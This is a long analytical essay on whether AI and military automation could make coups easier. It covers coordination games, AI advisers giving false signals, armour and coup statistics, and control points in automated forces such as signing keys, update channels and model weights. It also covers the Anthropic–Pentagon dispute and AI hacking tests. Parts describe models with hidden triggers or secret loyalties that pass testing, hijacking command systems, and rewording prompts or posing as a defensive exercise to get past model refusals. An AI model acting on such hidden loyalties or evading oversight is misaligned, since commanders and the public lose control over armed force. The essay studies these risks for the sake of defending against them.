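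Video is also weaker evidence than it was in 2016, because software can now produce a convincing recording of a president resigning or a general endorsing a coup. In Singh's account, a general on television is persuasive because he is taking a risk, and a fake recording involves no such risk. Once officers know that recordings can be faked, they will doubt genuine broadcasts as well. That probably hurts plotters more than governments, because under the payoffs used earlier, an officer with no reliable information stays loyal. But it would also make a real president's reply to a false report less convincing.

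Silence is a problem for governments too. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a contest in which both the state and an opposition leader can pay to shift what citizens believe. A regime on the brink of collapse does best to stop spending on messages, while the opposition keeps talking. Citizens in this model take messages at face value, but real officers draw conclusions from silence. Singh thought Maduro looked weak in 2019 because he took 12 hours to appear. Officers who hear nothing from the government can't tell whether it has given up or the plotters have cut its lines.

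### Would officers believe the adviser?

The evidence is indirect. Militaries already use AI decision support, and people who study it worry that users trust it too much. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, notes that people often accept the output of generally reliable systems even when they know the systems sometimes fail. He draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, expect the problem to be worse under time pressure, and warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves in response to a particular trigger. Forethought's plotters need a system like this, which officers trust but which has been secretly tampered with.

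These arguments concern targeting and planning, and neither source measured how much officers trust an AI system's information about their own army. Habits formed while reviewing target lists may not carry over to decisions about a coup. An officer deciding whether to join one has a much stronger reason to check the system's output, because he could be killed if the coup fails, while approving a bad target rarely puts his own life at risk.

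Pfaff distinguishes descriptions of the present from predictions and judgements of someone's intentions. An operator can in principle check a description, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, but nobody can check the other kinds of output in advance. A careful plotter would therefore rely more on a prediction such as "The coup will succeed" than on a description such as "The Third Brigade has joined the coup", which one phone call might disprove.

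Officers may also feel they have no time to check whether a message is true. In Capozza's model the winners purge the losers, so undecided people hurry to pick a side instead of waiting to see who wins. A false message then only has to be believed until enough of them have committed.

### The same tools in loyal hands

Bluffs like the one in Accra in 1967 work because officers don't know where the rest of the army is. Pfaff describes the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme as an effort to give commanders a continuous, integrated picture of operations. If the Ghanaian officers had had a shared map of unit positions, they would have seen most of the army still in barracks. They would also have known that their colleagues were looking at the same map, which would have made it a public signal in the government's favour.

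A loyal officer could also check whether an order carries a valid signature from the general who supposedly sent it. Secure messaging would let commanders who oppose the coup find one another quickly, when each might otherwise assume he is alone. All of this depends on the plotters not controlling the system. A shared map that they can edit is worse than no map, because it would spread a false picture as publicly as a broadcast.

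Using several independent advisers would weaken a single false signal. If the officer who began at 30% consults a second adviser, just as accurate as the first, and it reports that the coup is failing, the two reports cancel out and he is back at 30%. Forethought recommends that militaries use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems, mainly to protect against secret loyalties, and the same reasoning applies to advice. But its own scenario already has several suppliers, and the coup works because most officers chose the same one. Advisers from different companies would also repeat the same false claim if they all drew on one hacked stream of reports.

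In the ten-unit army from the earlier example, the plotters need six commanders. If all ten use the hacked adviser and believe it, the coup succeeds. If only four do, and each of the other six joins with probability 0.3, the chance of success is 58%, the same as with four automated units. If the other six have advisers that report the coup is failing, and this lowers each one's probability of joining to 0.1, the chance of success falls to about 11%.

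The four persuaded commanders are also less dependable than four automated units would be, because any of them might call a colleague, learn that the message was false and order his battalion back to barracks.

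## Did earlier military machines make coups easier?

No army has yet carried out a coup with automated units, so the closest evidence comes from machines that armies adopted earlier, above all tanks. Coups became rarer as armies around the world acquired more armour. Powell and Thyne's list has 123 attempts in the 1960s and only 22 in the 2010s. Even so, tanks seem useful to plotters. In Chile in 1973, rebel tanks shelled the presidential palace after Salvador Allende refused to surrender. In Greece in 1967, tanks occupied the ministries without bloodshed, because nobody had the means to oppose them.

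Multiparty elections also spread over those decades, and foreign governments became less tolerant of coups, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that armour affected coups. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compares countries to test whether it did.

### Armour and coup attempts, 1979 to 2019

Choulis and colleagues measured mechanization as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. Earlier researchers had compiled this figure for 153 countries in odd-numbered years up to 2001. The team extended it to 2019, filled in the even years by averaging the years on either side, and matched it with Powell and Thyne's coup data. This gave them 6,153 country-years (one country in one year), of which 155 had at least one coup attempt.

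They then estimated how the chance of an attempt varies with mechanization, controlling for military spending, regime type, income, economic growth, population, armed conflict, non-violent mass campaigns and the time since the last coup. With all these controls, the data cover 4,415 country-years up to 2014 and give these estimates:

| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance over ten years |
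|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 30% |
| About 3 (more than in three-quarters of country-years) | 1.8% | 17% |
| The highest level in the data | 0.6% | 6% |

In the last column, the risk is assumed to be the same every year. The effect is about as large as the effects other researchers have found for regime type or military spending.

The association held in every check they ran. They dropped the averaged years, and made sure that countries like the United States, which have a lot of armour and almost no coup risk, weren't driving the result. They added controls for the number of soldiers, spending per soldier, arms imports, inequality, alliances, colonial history, rivalries with other states, and worldwide trends in armour and coups. They had no data on which units hold the tanks, so they could only test indirectly whether leaders had kept the armour with loyal units.

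Knowing how much armour a country has does little to improve forecasts, however. Choulis and colleagues split the data into quarters and predicted each quarter from the other three, repeating the process ten times. Given one country-year with a coup attempt and one without, their model gave the first a higher risk 82.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.7% when they left mechanization out. The model did better without mechanization in three of the ten rounds.

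The study's main weakness is that it relies heavily on differences between countries, because armies change too slowly for comparisons of each country with its own past to give precise results. Countries with many tanks per soldier may have stable governments for reasons that no dataset records. Leaders who fear a coup might also keep tanks away from their officers, which would produce the same pattern. The association held in a model that allows influence in both directions, but such models rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

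### Why might tanks deter plotters?

The estimates link tanks to fewer coups, so the advantage tanks give in battle can't be their main effect on coups. That advantage may well help plotters in particular cases, because tanks can protect the plotters' troops on the way into the capital and overpower the guards when they arrive.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected new weapons to keep officers out of politics. He advised new democracies to "give them toys", meaning modern tanks, planes and artillery, which would keep officers happy and busy learning to use the equipment. Arms purchases also give senior officers opportunities to take bribes, another reason to like things as they are. Choulis and colleagues are sceptical, because an army that is content today can still use its new tanks against the government later. They also point out that armour is associated with fewer coups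 even when military spending is the same. But this is weaker evidence against Huntington's view than it seems, since two armies with equal budgets can differ in how pleased their officers are with what the money buys.

Another possibility is that armoured warfare takes so much technical training that it produces professional officers with no interest in politics. But professional training can also help plotters. In *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster found that military academies increase the risk of a coup, partly because officers form networks there.

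Choulis and colleagues prefer an explanation that builds on Singh's coordination game. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can't know how many units will support them. If they guess wrong and both sides have tanks, the army may fight a small war in the capital. This happened in Afghanistan in 1990, when General Tanai's tank brigade fought the armoured units of a paramilitary police force. The more armour an army has, the worse such a mistake would be, so plotters have more reason not to attempt a coup.

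Tanks also make a coup harder to hide. Armies usually keep them outside the capital, where there is room to store them and train with them, so plotters have to drive them in along roads that loyal troops or crowds can block. In Turkey in 2016, many tanks never left their bases because civilians blocked the gates. The plotters in Ghana in 1966 avoided this problem by attacking the president's residence with infantry.

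Armoured vehicles also make it harder to bluff. Senior officers know roughly how many each unit has, so they can judge whether a rebel colonel is as strong as he claims.

The statistics can't show which of these explanations is right, because Choulis and colleagues had no measure of what officers expected or feared.

### Starting a coup and joining one

Mechanized armies attempted fewer coups, but Choulis and colleagues also found that mechanization made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded. The officer's payoffs in the earlier example could explain both results.

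Suppose plotters value success at +8, because they get to govern if they win, failure at −8, and doing nothing at 0. They go ahead if they think the chance of success is above 50%. Now suppose armour makes fighting bloodier and lowers the payoff for anyone on the losing side by another 6 points. Failure is then worth −14 to the plotters, and they need at least a 64% chance of success.

Once a coup is under way, the extra bloodshed makes it worse for an officer to pick the losing side. Joining a coup that fails goes from −8 to −14, and staying loyal to a government that falls goes from −4 to −10. But the chance of success he needs before joining barely changes, from 57% to 54%. The prospect of extra bloodshed is a good reason not to start a coup, but it has little effect on which side an officer picks.

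If this were armour's only effect, the remaining attempts should succeed more often, since plotters would wait for better odds. Choulis and colleagues found no such increase. Perhaps tanks also make each attempt harder to carry out, as the paper's examples of blocked gates and barricades suggest, or the data may include too few coups to detect an increase.

### Is a larger army harder to turn?

Tanks change what officers stand to lose, but the argument about automation is mainly about how many people have to agree to a coup. The closest measure of that in the older data is the size of the army.

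Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) found that governments deter coups by giving the military more resources and by creating obstacles to coordination, such as rival armed forces. Powell also argues that a larger army makes it harder for plotters to recruit and coordinate, and found fewer attempts where armies were larger. Bell and Sudduth found the same pattern, as did Böhmelt and Pilster. But Arbatli and Arbatli, who measured army size as soldiers per head of population, got an estimate with the opposite sign.

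Results like these depend a good deal on which other variables researchers include in their models. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups by running over three million regressions with different combinations of variables. They called a cause robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero. Slow economic growth and government crises met this standard, but the number of soldiers, military spending and the division of the armed forces did not.

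This contradicts Powell's conclusion that the characteristics of the military matter far more than the economy. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a variable can fail such a strict test and still influence coups. They didn't test mechanization.

If larger armies do have fewer coups because plotters must win over more people, then replacing soldiers with machines should make coups more likely. This is the older evidence that best supports the argument about automation, though the support is weak. The data on tanks point the other way. If a government dismissed half its soldiers and kept all its tanks, it would have twice as many tanks per soldier, which is associated with fewer coups, but also a smaller army, which may be associated with more.

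### What changes without a crew?

The tanks in these data needed crews, so a tank brigade joined a coup only if its commander decided to and its crews were willing to drive into the capital. Buying tanks made the consequences of officers' mistakes worse, but about as many commanders still had to agree. The tank data are therefore evidence against the view that more powerful weapons make coups more likely, but they are not evidence for or against the claim that obedient machines would remove the need for agreement.

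They do suggest that automation could weaken a deterrent. If plotters hold back for fear of killing fellow soldiers, they have less to fear when machines do the fighting. Disputes between countries offer some evidence for this. In GPS Daily's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg says that leaders are more willing to use uncrewed aircraft, and less likely to retaliate when they lose one, because nobody was on board. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* similarly argues that autonomous weapons greatly reduce the casualties and political damage from using force. Officers in a coup aren't in the same position as governments in a border dispute, but they too would have no deaths to avenge if they lost only machines.

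In the example above, a bloodless clash between machines would bring the plotters' threshold back down from 64% to 50%. The threshold wouldn't fall further for this reason alone, because the plotters would still face prison or a firing squad if they lost. If they sent machines against human-led units, soldiers would still die, all of them on the government's side.

Two machine forces could also do enormous damage to a capital and its residents. In past coups, commanders often gave up before that point, as the Soviet plotters did in 1991 when an attack on the parliament began to look bloody. A commander whose own soldiers are not at risk has less reason to stop. Some of the deterrent would probably remain, because a plotter who hopes to govern the country would still want to avoid wrecking it, but how much would remain is a guess.

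Armed ground robots would be as hard to hide as tanks because they would have to use the same gates and roads, and a crowd could block them. Small drones would be easier to hide. They could take off from a warehouse in the city and fly over the crowd.

Automated forces might make bluffing easier again. Officers can count a rival's tanks, but they can't see who holds the credentials for a fleet of drones. A plotter could claim to control machines that the government controls, and the claim would be hard to disprove before the machines moved.

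Research on drones is more relevant to this question than research on tanks, but most of it is about war between countries or the use of force by rulers. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) looks at six possible uses of drones and suggests that domestic repression might be among the most consequential. It gives much the same reason as the reader's comment on Roff's post, which is that a ruler would need fewer people willing to fire, and loyalists could supervise them. It also cites research showing that autocrats are especially likely to seek armed drones.

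Tanks did not give rulers the same advantage. Lyall and Wilson, whose work Choulis and colleagues cite, found that governments with more mechanized armies were less likely to defeat insurgents.

The drone research supports the idea that machines help rulers get around soldiers who refuse to shoot, but it doesn't show that machines help a coup plotter get around other commanders.

Horowitz and colleagues also noted that the drones of 2016 could not take and hold territory, which coup plotters usually need to do. Ukraine's army has since partly overcome that limit. Severini (2026) reports in *War by Other Means* that in December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade used aerial drones and ground robots with machine guns to overrun Russian positions near Lyptsi and set up a defensive perimeter, with no soldiers on the battlefield. But soldiers piloted the machines remotely, and in a coup they could have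 refused to do so.

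## What would someone have to control to command an automated force, and could others take it back?

If robots like those near Lyptsi had no pilots who could refuse, they would do whatever their software accepted as an order. Commanders, administrators, engineers, network operators and mechanics can all affect what the software accepts, so if a plotter captures one part of the system, someone else may still be able to undo it.

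### One order, from general to drone

Suppose a general in a heavily automated army wants forty armed drones to guard the bridges into the capital.

The general probably starts with a map and some options that AI software has prepared. Anyone who can tamper with that software can change what the general sees and therefore decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover such advisory systems. A superior such as the defence minister can still cancel the order at this stage.

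The general enters the order into the command-and-control (C2) software, which turns it into tasks for particular drones, with routes and limits on what they may attack. An administrator of the software can suspend the general's account or assign the drones to another commander. The software may also misinterpret the order. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that goes beyond what its commander intended.

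The software then signs each task with a secret key. The people who manage the keys can cancel the general's key or issue a valid one to someone else. The signed tasks go out over a radio or satellite link. The link's operators can delay or block the tasks but can't rewrite them, because an altered task would no longer match its signature.

Each drone checks the signature on a task against a stored list of accepted keys. If the signature is valid, the drone passes the task to its onboard model, which flies the drone and may choose its targets. Engineers who can install new software can change both the list and the model. A mechanic can stop the drone by leaving the battery out.

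The drones' reports come back over the same link. The general sees forty symbols beside the bridges and has to trust that the drones are there. Someone who can alter the reports could hide for a while that the drones have gone elsewhere.

### Lawful authority and the people who run the software

To see how far each kind of control reaches, suppose software now runs all ten units of the army in the earlier examples, and six are still enough to seize power.

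A head of state with lawful command of all ten units doesn't need to break into the system, because his orders are genuine, his keys are valid, and the people who run the networks are used to carrying out his instructions. But the drones can't detect whether he still has lawful authority, so if parliament removes him, they will keep accepting his key until somebody cancels it. A head of state without personal access to the system also needs other people to enter and sign the orders.

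Legislatures also have some authority over the software. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress was considering withholding half the funding for the US Army's new command system until the Army could show that it worked. Congress can use its control of funding to shape a system before the Army fields it, but that process is too slow to be much use during a coup.

An administrator of the command-and-control (C2) software decides whose orders it passes on, and may reach all ten units if they share one system. Unlike a general who announces a coup, he doesn't need anyone to believe him, because the software only checks what his account allows him to do. But he may be unable to sign orders if the army keeps its signing keys in separate equipment that other people control.

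The US Army's experience shows that it is hard to limit what each user can do. In an internal memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, who was responsible for authorising the prototype of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), wrote that it should count as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

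The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the Army had worked with the developer to rank and reduce the vulnerabilities (Collins 2025). Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 security teams were scanning new software continuously, every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before use, and Army Cyber Command had tested the system's defences. These procedures are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from them how many flaws remain.

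The memo described an early prototype and dealt mainly with access to information, and security reviews are meant to find such problems. Soldiers used NGC2 to fire 26 live howitzer missions in a test that year, but crews still operated the guns. A plotter with access to that prototype might have learned where every unit was, and perhaps misled its commander, but could not have fired a howitzer without its crew.

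### Keys and radio links

The number of units a stolen key controls depends on whose key it is. A unit commander's key controls one of the ten units, but the office that issues keys can take control of all ten because it can create a new key for anyone.

A signing key lets its holder give only the orders that the system permits from that holder. It doesn't change the onboard model, so a signed order to fire on a parliament may fail if the model refuses it. The key's rightful owners can also make it useless by canceling it, provided the cancellation reaches the machines.

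Controlling the communications link mostly lets someone block other people's commands. Without a key, they can't give the drones new tasks. A satellite operator might cut off all ten units, while a jammer affects only those within range. A plotter who commands three units and can cut off the other seven may not need to command six. But human-led forces could still intervene, and drones that already have their orders might carry on without the link.

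### Copying a model and choosing which one runs

Someone who steals the files containing a model's weights can run the model on other computers. The thief could study how it responds to different orders, or put it into machines of his own. But the drones in the field keep running the weights already on board, so altering the stolen copy does not affect them.

Deciding which weights the deployed drones run gives control over them. The update channel is the route by which new software or weights are approved and installed on deployed systems. Whoever controls it can replace a model that refuses illegal orders with one that obeys them. In many designs they could also replace the list of accepted keys, which would reverse an earlier cancellation. If all ten units share one update channel, it is probably the most powerful single point of control in the system. Its weakness is that updates take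 time, because machines have to connect to receive them and other people normally test a new version first.

Training the model gives another kind of control, because it influences how every unit that runs the model will respond to every later order. But the people who trained it may not be able to send it new instructions once the army has installed it. They would have to anticipate the situation during training or have some way to reach the machines later.

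### What could Anthropic do to a model the Pentagon was already running?

A legal dispute in 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence about how these kinds of control interact. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of special versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and by early March Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk.

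Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. If so, the supplier would have had some control over a system already in use. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company denied this, telling an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

A judge in California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the company's unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what the Department asks it. A deployed Claude model changes only when someone replaces it with a newly trained one, and cloud companies and the Department test each new model before approving it. So Anthropic couldn't command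 the copies the Department was running, even though it had trained the weights.

The two restrictions existed only in the contract. The judge found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used the model. Such a ban might make an honest official hesitate, but it wouldn't stop a plotter who was already breaking the law.

Restrictions built into a product work without anyone at the company watching. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to step in to make the model usable for the agency's work. Such restrictions would also constrain a plotter, unless he could change the model or word his prompts to get around them.

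On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch and consider that the model was unpredictable, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. In the 2–1 ruling, Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also describes the dissent by Judge Henderson, who thought the law covered deliberate subversion but not a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

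Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it. The legal outcome is therefore uncertain, but the two courts' accounts of who controls what are compatible. The supplier cannot control the version running today, but it has considerable influence over the next one.

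The developer's influence depends on how well the customer can test its models. The Department can reject a new version, but its testers can't read a model's intentions from billions of numbers. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and check how it responds. A model with a secret loyalty might behave normally in all of those tests. The judge noted that the government hadn't explained why its testing would miss hidden biases. That was a fair criticism of the government's legal case, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch them. Other developers' models pose the same problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

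It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to drones. Claude Gov reached the Department through other companies' platforms. A drone manufacturer might keep a permanent connection to its products for maintenance, and that would give it much more control than Anthropic had.

### Forethought's four routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Each uses different control points, so different people might be able to stop it:

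| Route | What the plotter controls | Who might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Lawful authority, plus models that put one leader's orders first | Staff who manage keys, updates or supplies |
| Secret loyalties | The models, which the military installs itself | Testers before installation; operators who can cut links or power |
| Hacking | Administration, keys, updates or links | Staff who notice in time; units the attacker can't reach |
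| Secret build-up of new forces | A separate force, with its own keys and models | The existing armed forces and police |

The first route is the hardest for a security team to deal with, because the leader's key is genuine and the model behaves as its designers intended. Better protection against hackers would make the leader's control more reliable. To stop him, the staff would have to cut off the person the system identifies as their lawful commander.

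Machines with secret loyalties serve someone other than their lawful commanders, even if those commanders hold the keys. Forethought imagines a scenario in which Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised US government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them put a hidden loyalty into every later generation. The military tests these systems, finds nothing wrong and deploys them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, the generals can't countermand them.

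A hidden loyalty doesn't by itself give Reeves a way to reach the robots. If an independent service ran the communication networks, it might be able to block his orders. Forethought thinks the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may be long before the military buys anything, because a company's internal AI systems could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build. In April 2025, Forethought judged that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because doing so took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. It expected this to become easier as AI took over the research.

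A plotter who secretly builds a new force avoids the army's control points altogether. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company with a near monopoly on advanced AI builds factories and general-purpose robots, and its chief executive orders them to produce thousands of small armed drones. A president or a general might instead misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. A copy of a capable model's weights would help most on this route, because the plotter decides what software the new machines run.

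The plotter would still have to defeat the existing army's human-led units or count on their officers to stand aside.

### How much could a hacker take at once?

Forethought expects a hacker to disable some systems and seize others. A coup requires control of many systems at about the same time, so a hacker's chance of staging one depends heavily on whether the systems share software.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into any one of the ten units. If the units run unrelated software, and success against one doesn't help against the next, the chance of breaking into at least six is about 0.6%. If they all run the same software, and an attack that works on one works on all, the chance is 20%. Real forces fall between these extremes because even different systems often share components.

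Sharing software lets an army's units exchange information easily and lets engineers fix a flaw everywhere once they find it. Until mid-2026 the US Army was testing two versions of NGC2, from Anduril and Lockheed Martin, with different divisions. In June it chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for the system, according to DefenseScoop (2026), under a contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. A common layer makes the Army easier to coordinate, but it is also a more valuable target for an attacker. Sharing a data layer doesn't require sharing command, though, and units that use it can still have separate keys and weapons software.

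AI has become much better at breaking into networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

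The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary user would face the safeguards, but the plotters Forethought describes are heads of state, officers and company executives, who might be able to get a model without safeguards, so the test with safeguards off is the relevant one for them.

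Active defenders could make a larger difference, because people watch military networks. Parts of a network may also have no outside connection. After getting in, an attacker would still have to gain the ability to give orders that the machines in enough units would accept, before anyone cut him off. AISI's result doesn't show that a model could do all that, but anyone planning a command system today should assume that attackers will keep improving after it enters service.

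Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an attack, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group used an AI model for most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, with people intervening at only a few points. The group presented the work to the model as an authorised defensive exercise, so any training to refuse harmful requests didn't prevent the attack. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and it is hard to say which side will gain more.

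### Could others take control back?

Suppose a plotter has gained command of six of the ten units, and their drones are on the way to the capital. The government's natural response is to cancel the plotter's keys. This works only if the drones receive the cancellation, so a plotter who has already sent his orders might want to cut the link.

The government could instead jam the link to stop further orders. The effect would depend on how the designers programmed the drones to respond to losing contact. Jamming could end the coup if the drones return to base, but if they finish their last task, it would prevent the government from recalling them. Armies have a reason to make drones finish their task, because a foreign enemy will also try to jam them.

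Replacing a compromised model would probably take too long to stop a coup. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products in March 2026, its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days. That was for an orderly withdrawal, and an emergency replacement might be faster, but coups are often over within a day or two.

People can also stop machines physically, by refusing to recharge drones or reload their weapons. A force that has to land every few hours depends heavily on the people who do this work. They lose this power if the force has operational autonomy, meaning that it can fuel, arm, repair, move and guard itself without human labour. But the plotter may not need operational autonomy if the machines can capture the government in a single flight.

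A hacker who relies on the network can't reach units that aren't connected to it, but those units also can't receive a warning, a new key or a corrected model through it. An old-fashioned infantry battalion with its own radios might be one of the most useful units a government has during such a coup, if its officers are willing to fight machines.

A rival service with separate software, keys and commanders can resist with its own machines. The navy's drones would keep working even if someone captured the army's update channel. But the navy's commander would have to decide whether to use them, without knowing what the air force and the police would do.

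### When two people send valid orders

A fight over control doesn't always create a coordination problem. If a foreign hacker steals a general's key, two people can send orders with the same signature. Once the general notices, the people who run the system may be too slow to stop the hacker, but they all want the same outcome and none of them is considering changing sides.

In a constitutional crisis, by contrast, two people may both have valid keys. Suppose parliament votes to remove the president, who calls the vote illegal. The president and the acting president then give the drones conflicting orders, one to surround parliament and the other to stay where they are. The drones might follow the most recent order or the more senior key, but neither rule determines who holds office. The staff who manage the keys could decide which order the drones follow by cancelling one of the keys.

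If a single office manages the keys for all ten units, its director can decide alone. She may fear choosing the losing side, but she doesn't have to guess what other key managers will do. If five offices each manage two units, the president needs three of them to leave his key in place. Each director then faces much the same problem as the officer who hears about a coup at dawn, because her best choice depends on what the other four will do.

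In an ordinary coup, though, the plotters need officers to act for them. Here the president's machines are already moving, so his opponents need the directors to act. A director who does nothing can later claim she didn't know which order was lawful.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to a director whoever wins. Cancelling the president's key is worth +2 to her if he loses and −8 if he wins. If he wins with probability *p*, cancelling has an expected value of 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 2 − 10*p*, so she does better by cancelling only if *p* is below 20%. She might leave his key active even if she thinks he will probably lose. If three of the five directors reason this way, he keeps his six units. Uncertainty about who will win, which protects a government from ordinary plotters, would then protect the president.

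Keys could instead expire every day unless the directors renewed them. The president would then need three directors to renew them, and his machines would stop if the directors did nothing. Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, are also safe by default, because a weapon stays locked until someone supplies the code.

The directors also need time. If the machines can capture parliament in an hour and the directors take until evening to find out what the others think, whether they can coordinate makes no difference to the outcome. A public signal would help them, as it helps officers. If the supreme court issued a ruling on live television, all five would learn at once which side the others could safely join.

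Even with enough time, five directors are easier to coerce than an officer corps. A plotter could put a guard in each of five offices, but not beside every battalion commander. The directors have no soldiers of their own, so their choice might depend on who controls the building.

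## How much military work is automated today?

No country has an army that software could run by itself. By December 2026 the most advanced forces had automated much of the work of finding targets, a growing share of staff work and parts of a drone pilot's job. People still make most decisions to fire and do nearly all the physical work that keeps machines in the field.

Lethal autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without a further human decision. A weapon with lethal autonomy can still depend on people for everything else. Some missiles choose their own targets, for example, but soldiers have to drive them to the launcher, load them and guard them.

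### Finding targets

The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, marks likely targets and ranks them. The Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Maven played a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US air campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures don't show how many strikes began with a suggestion from Maven, or how many suggestions people rejected.

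US doctrine still requires people to positively identify each target, weigh the likely harm to civilians against military necessity, and have a lawyer review the strike before a commander approves it. If this takes a team 20 minutes per target, Maven's pace of a thousand targets a day would keep 14 teams busy around the clock. Project Maven reports that it has since reached 5,000 in a day, which would take about 70 teams. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would take more than 330. To keep up, a military has to add reviewers or shorten the reviews.

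Something like this may have happened in Gaza. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. Officers estimated the error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged if it applied to the whole list. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account.

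Maven's current accuracy is hard to judge. In 2024 tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has published no comparable test of the version it used in Iran. Human targeting also fails. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error.

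### Planning and staff work

AI can spread quickly in military staff work, such as drafting orders, comparing options and tracking units, because much of it happens on computers. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Not everyone with access necessarily uses it, and much of the use is presumably ordinary office work. In May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply advanced models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

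A newer project, Agent Network, automates work closer to command. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Commanders make those decisions, although they may increasingly choose among options written by software.

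The announcement is weak evidence of how much commanders use the system. Agent Network is one of seven priority AI projects under a strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. First demonstrations were due within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had missed that deadline by mid-August.

### Flying and firing

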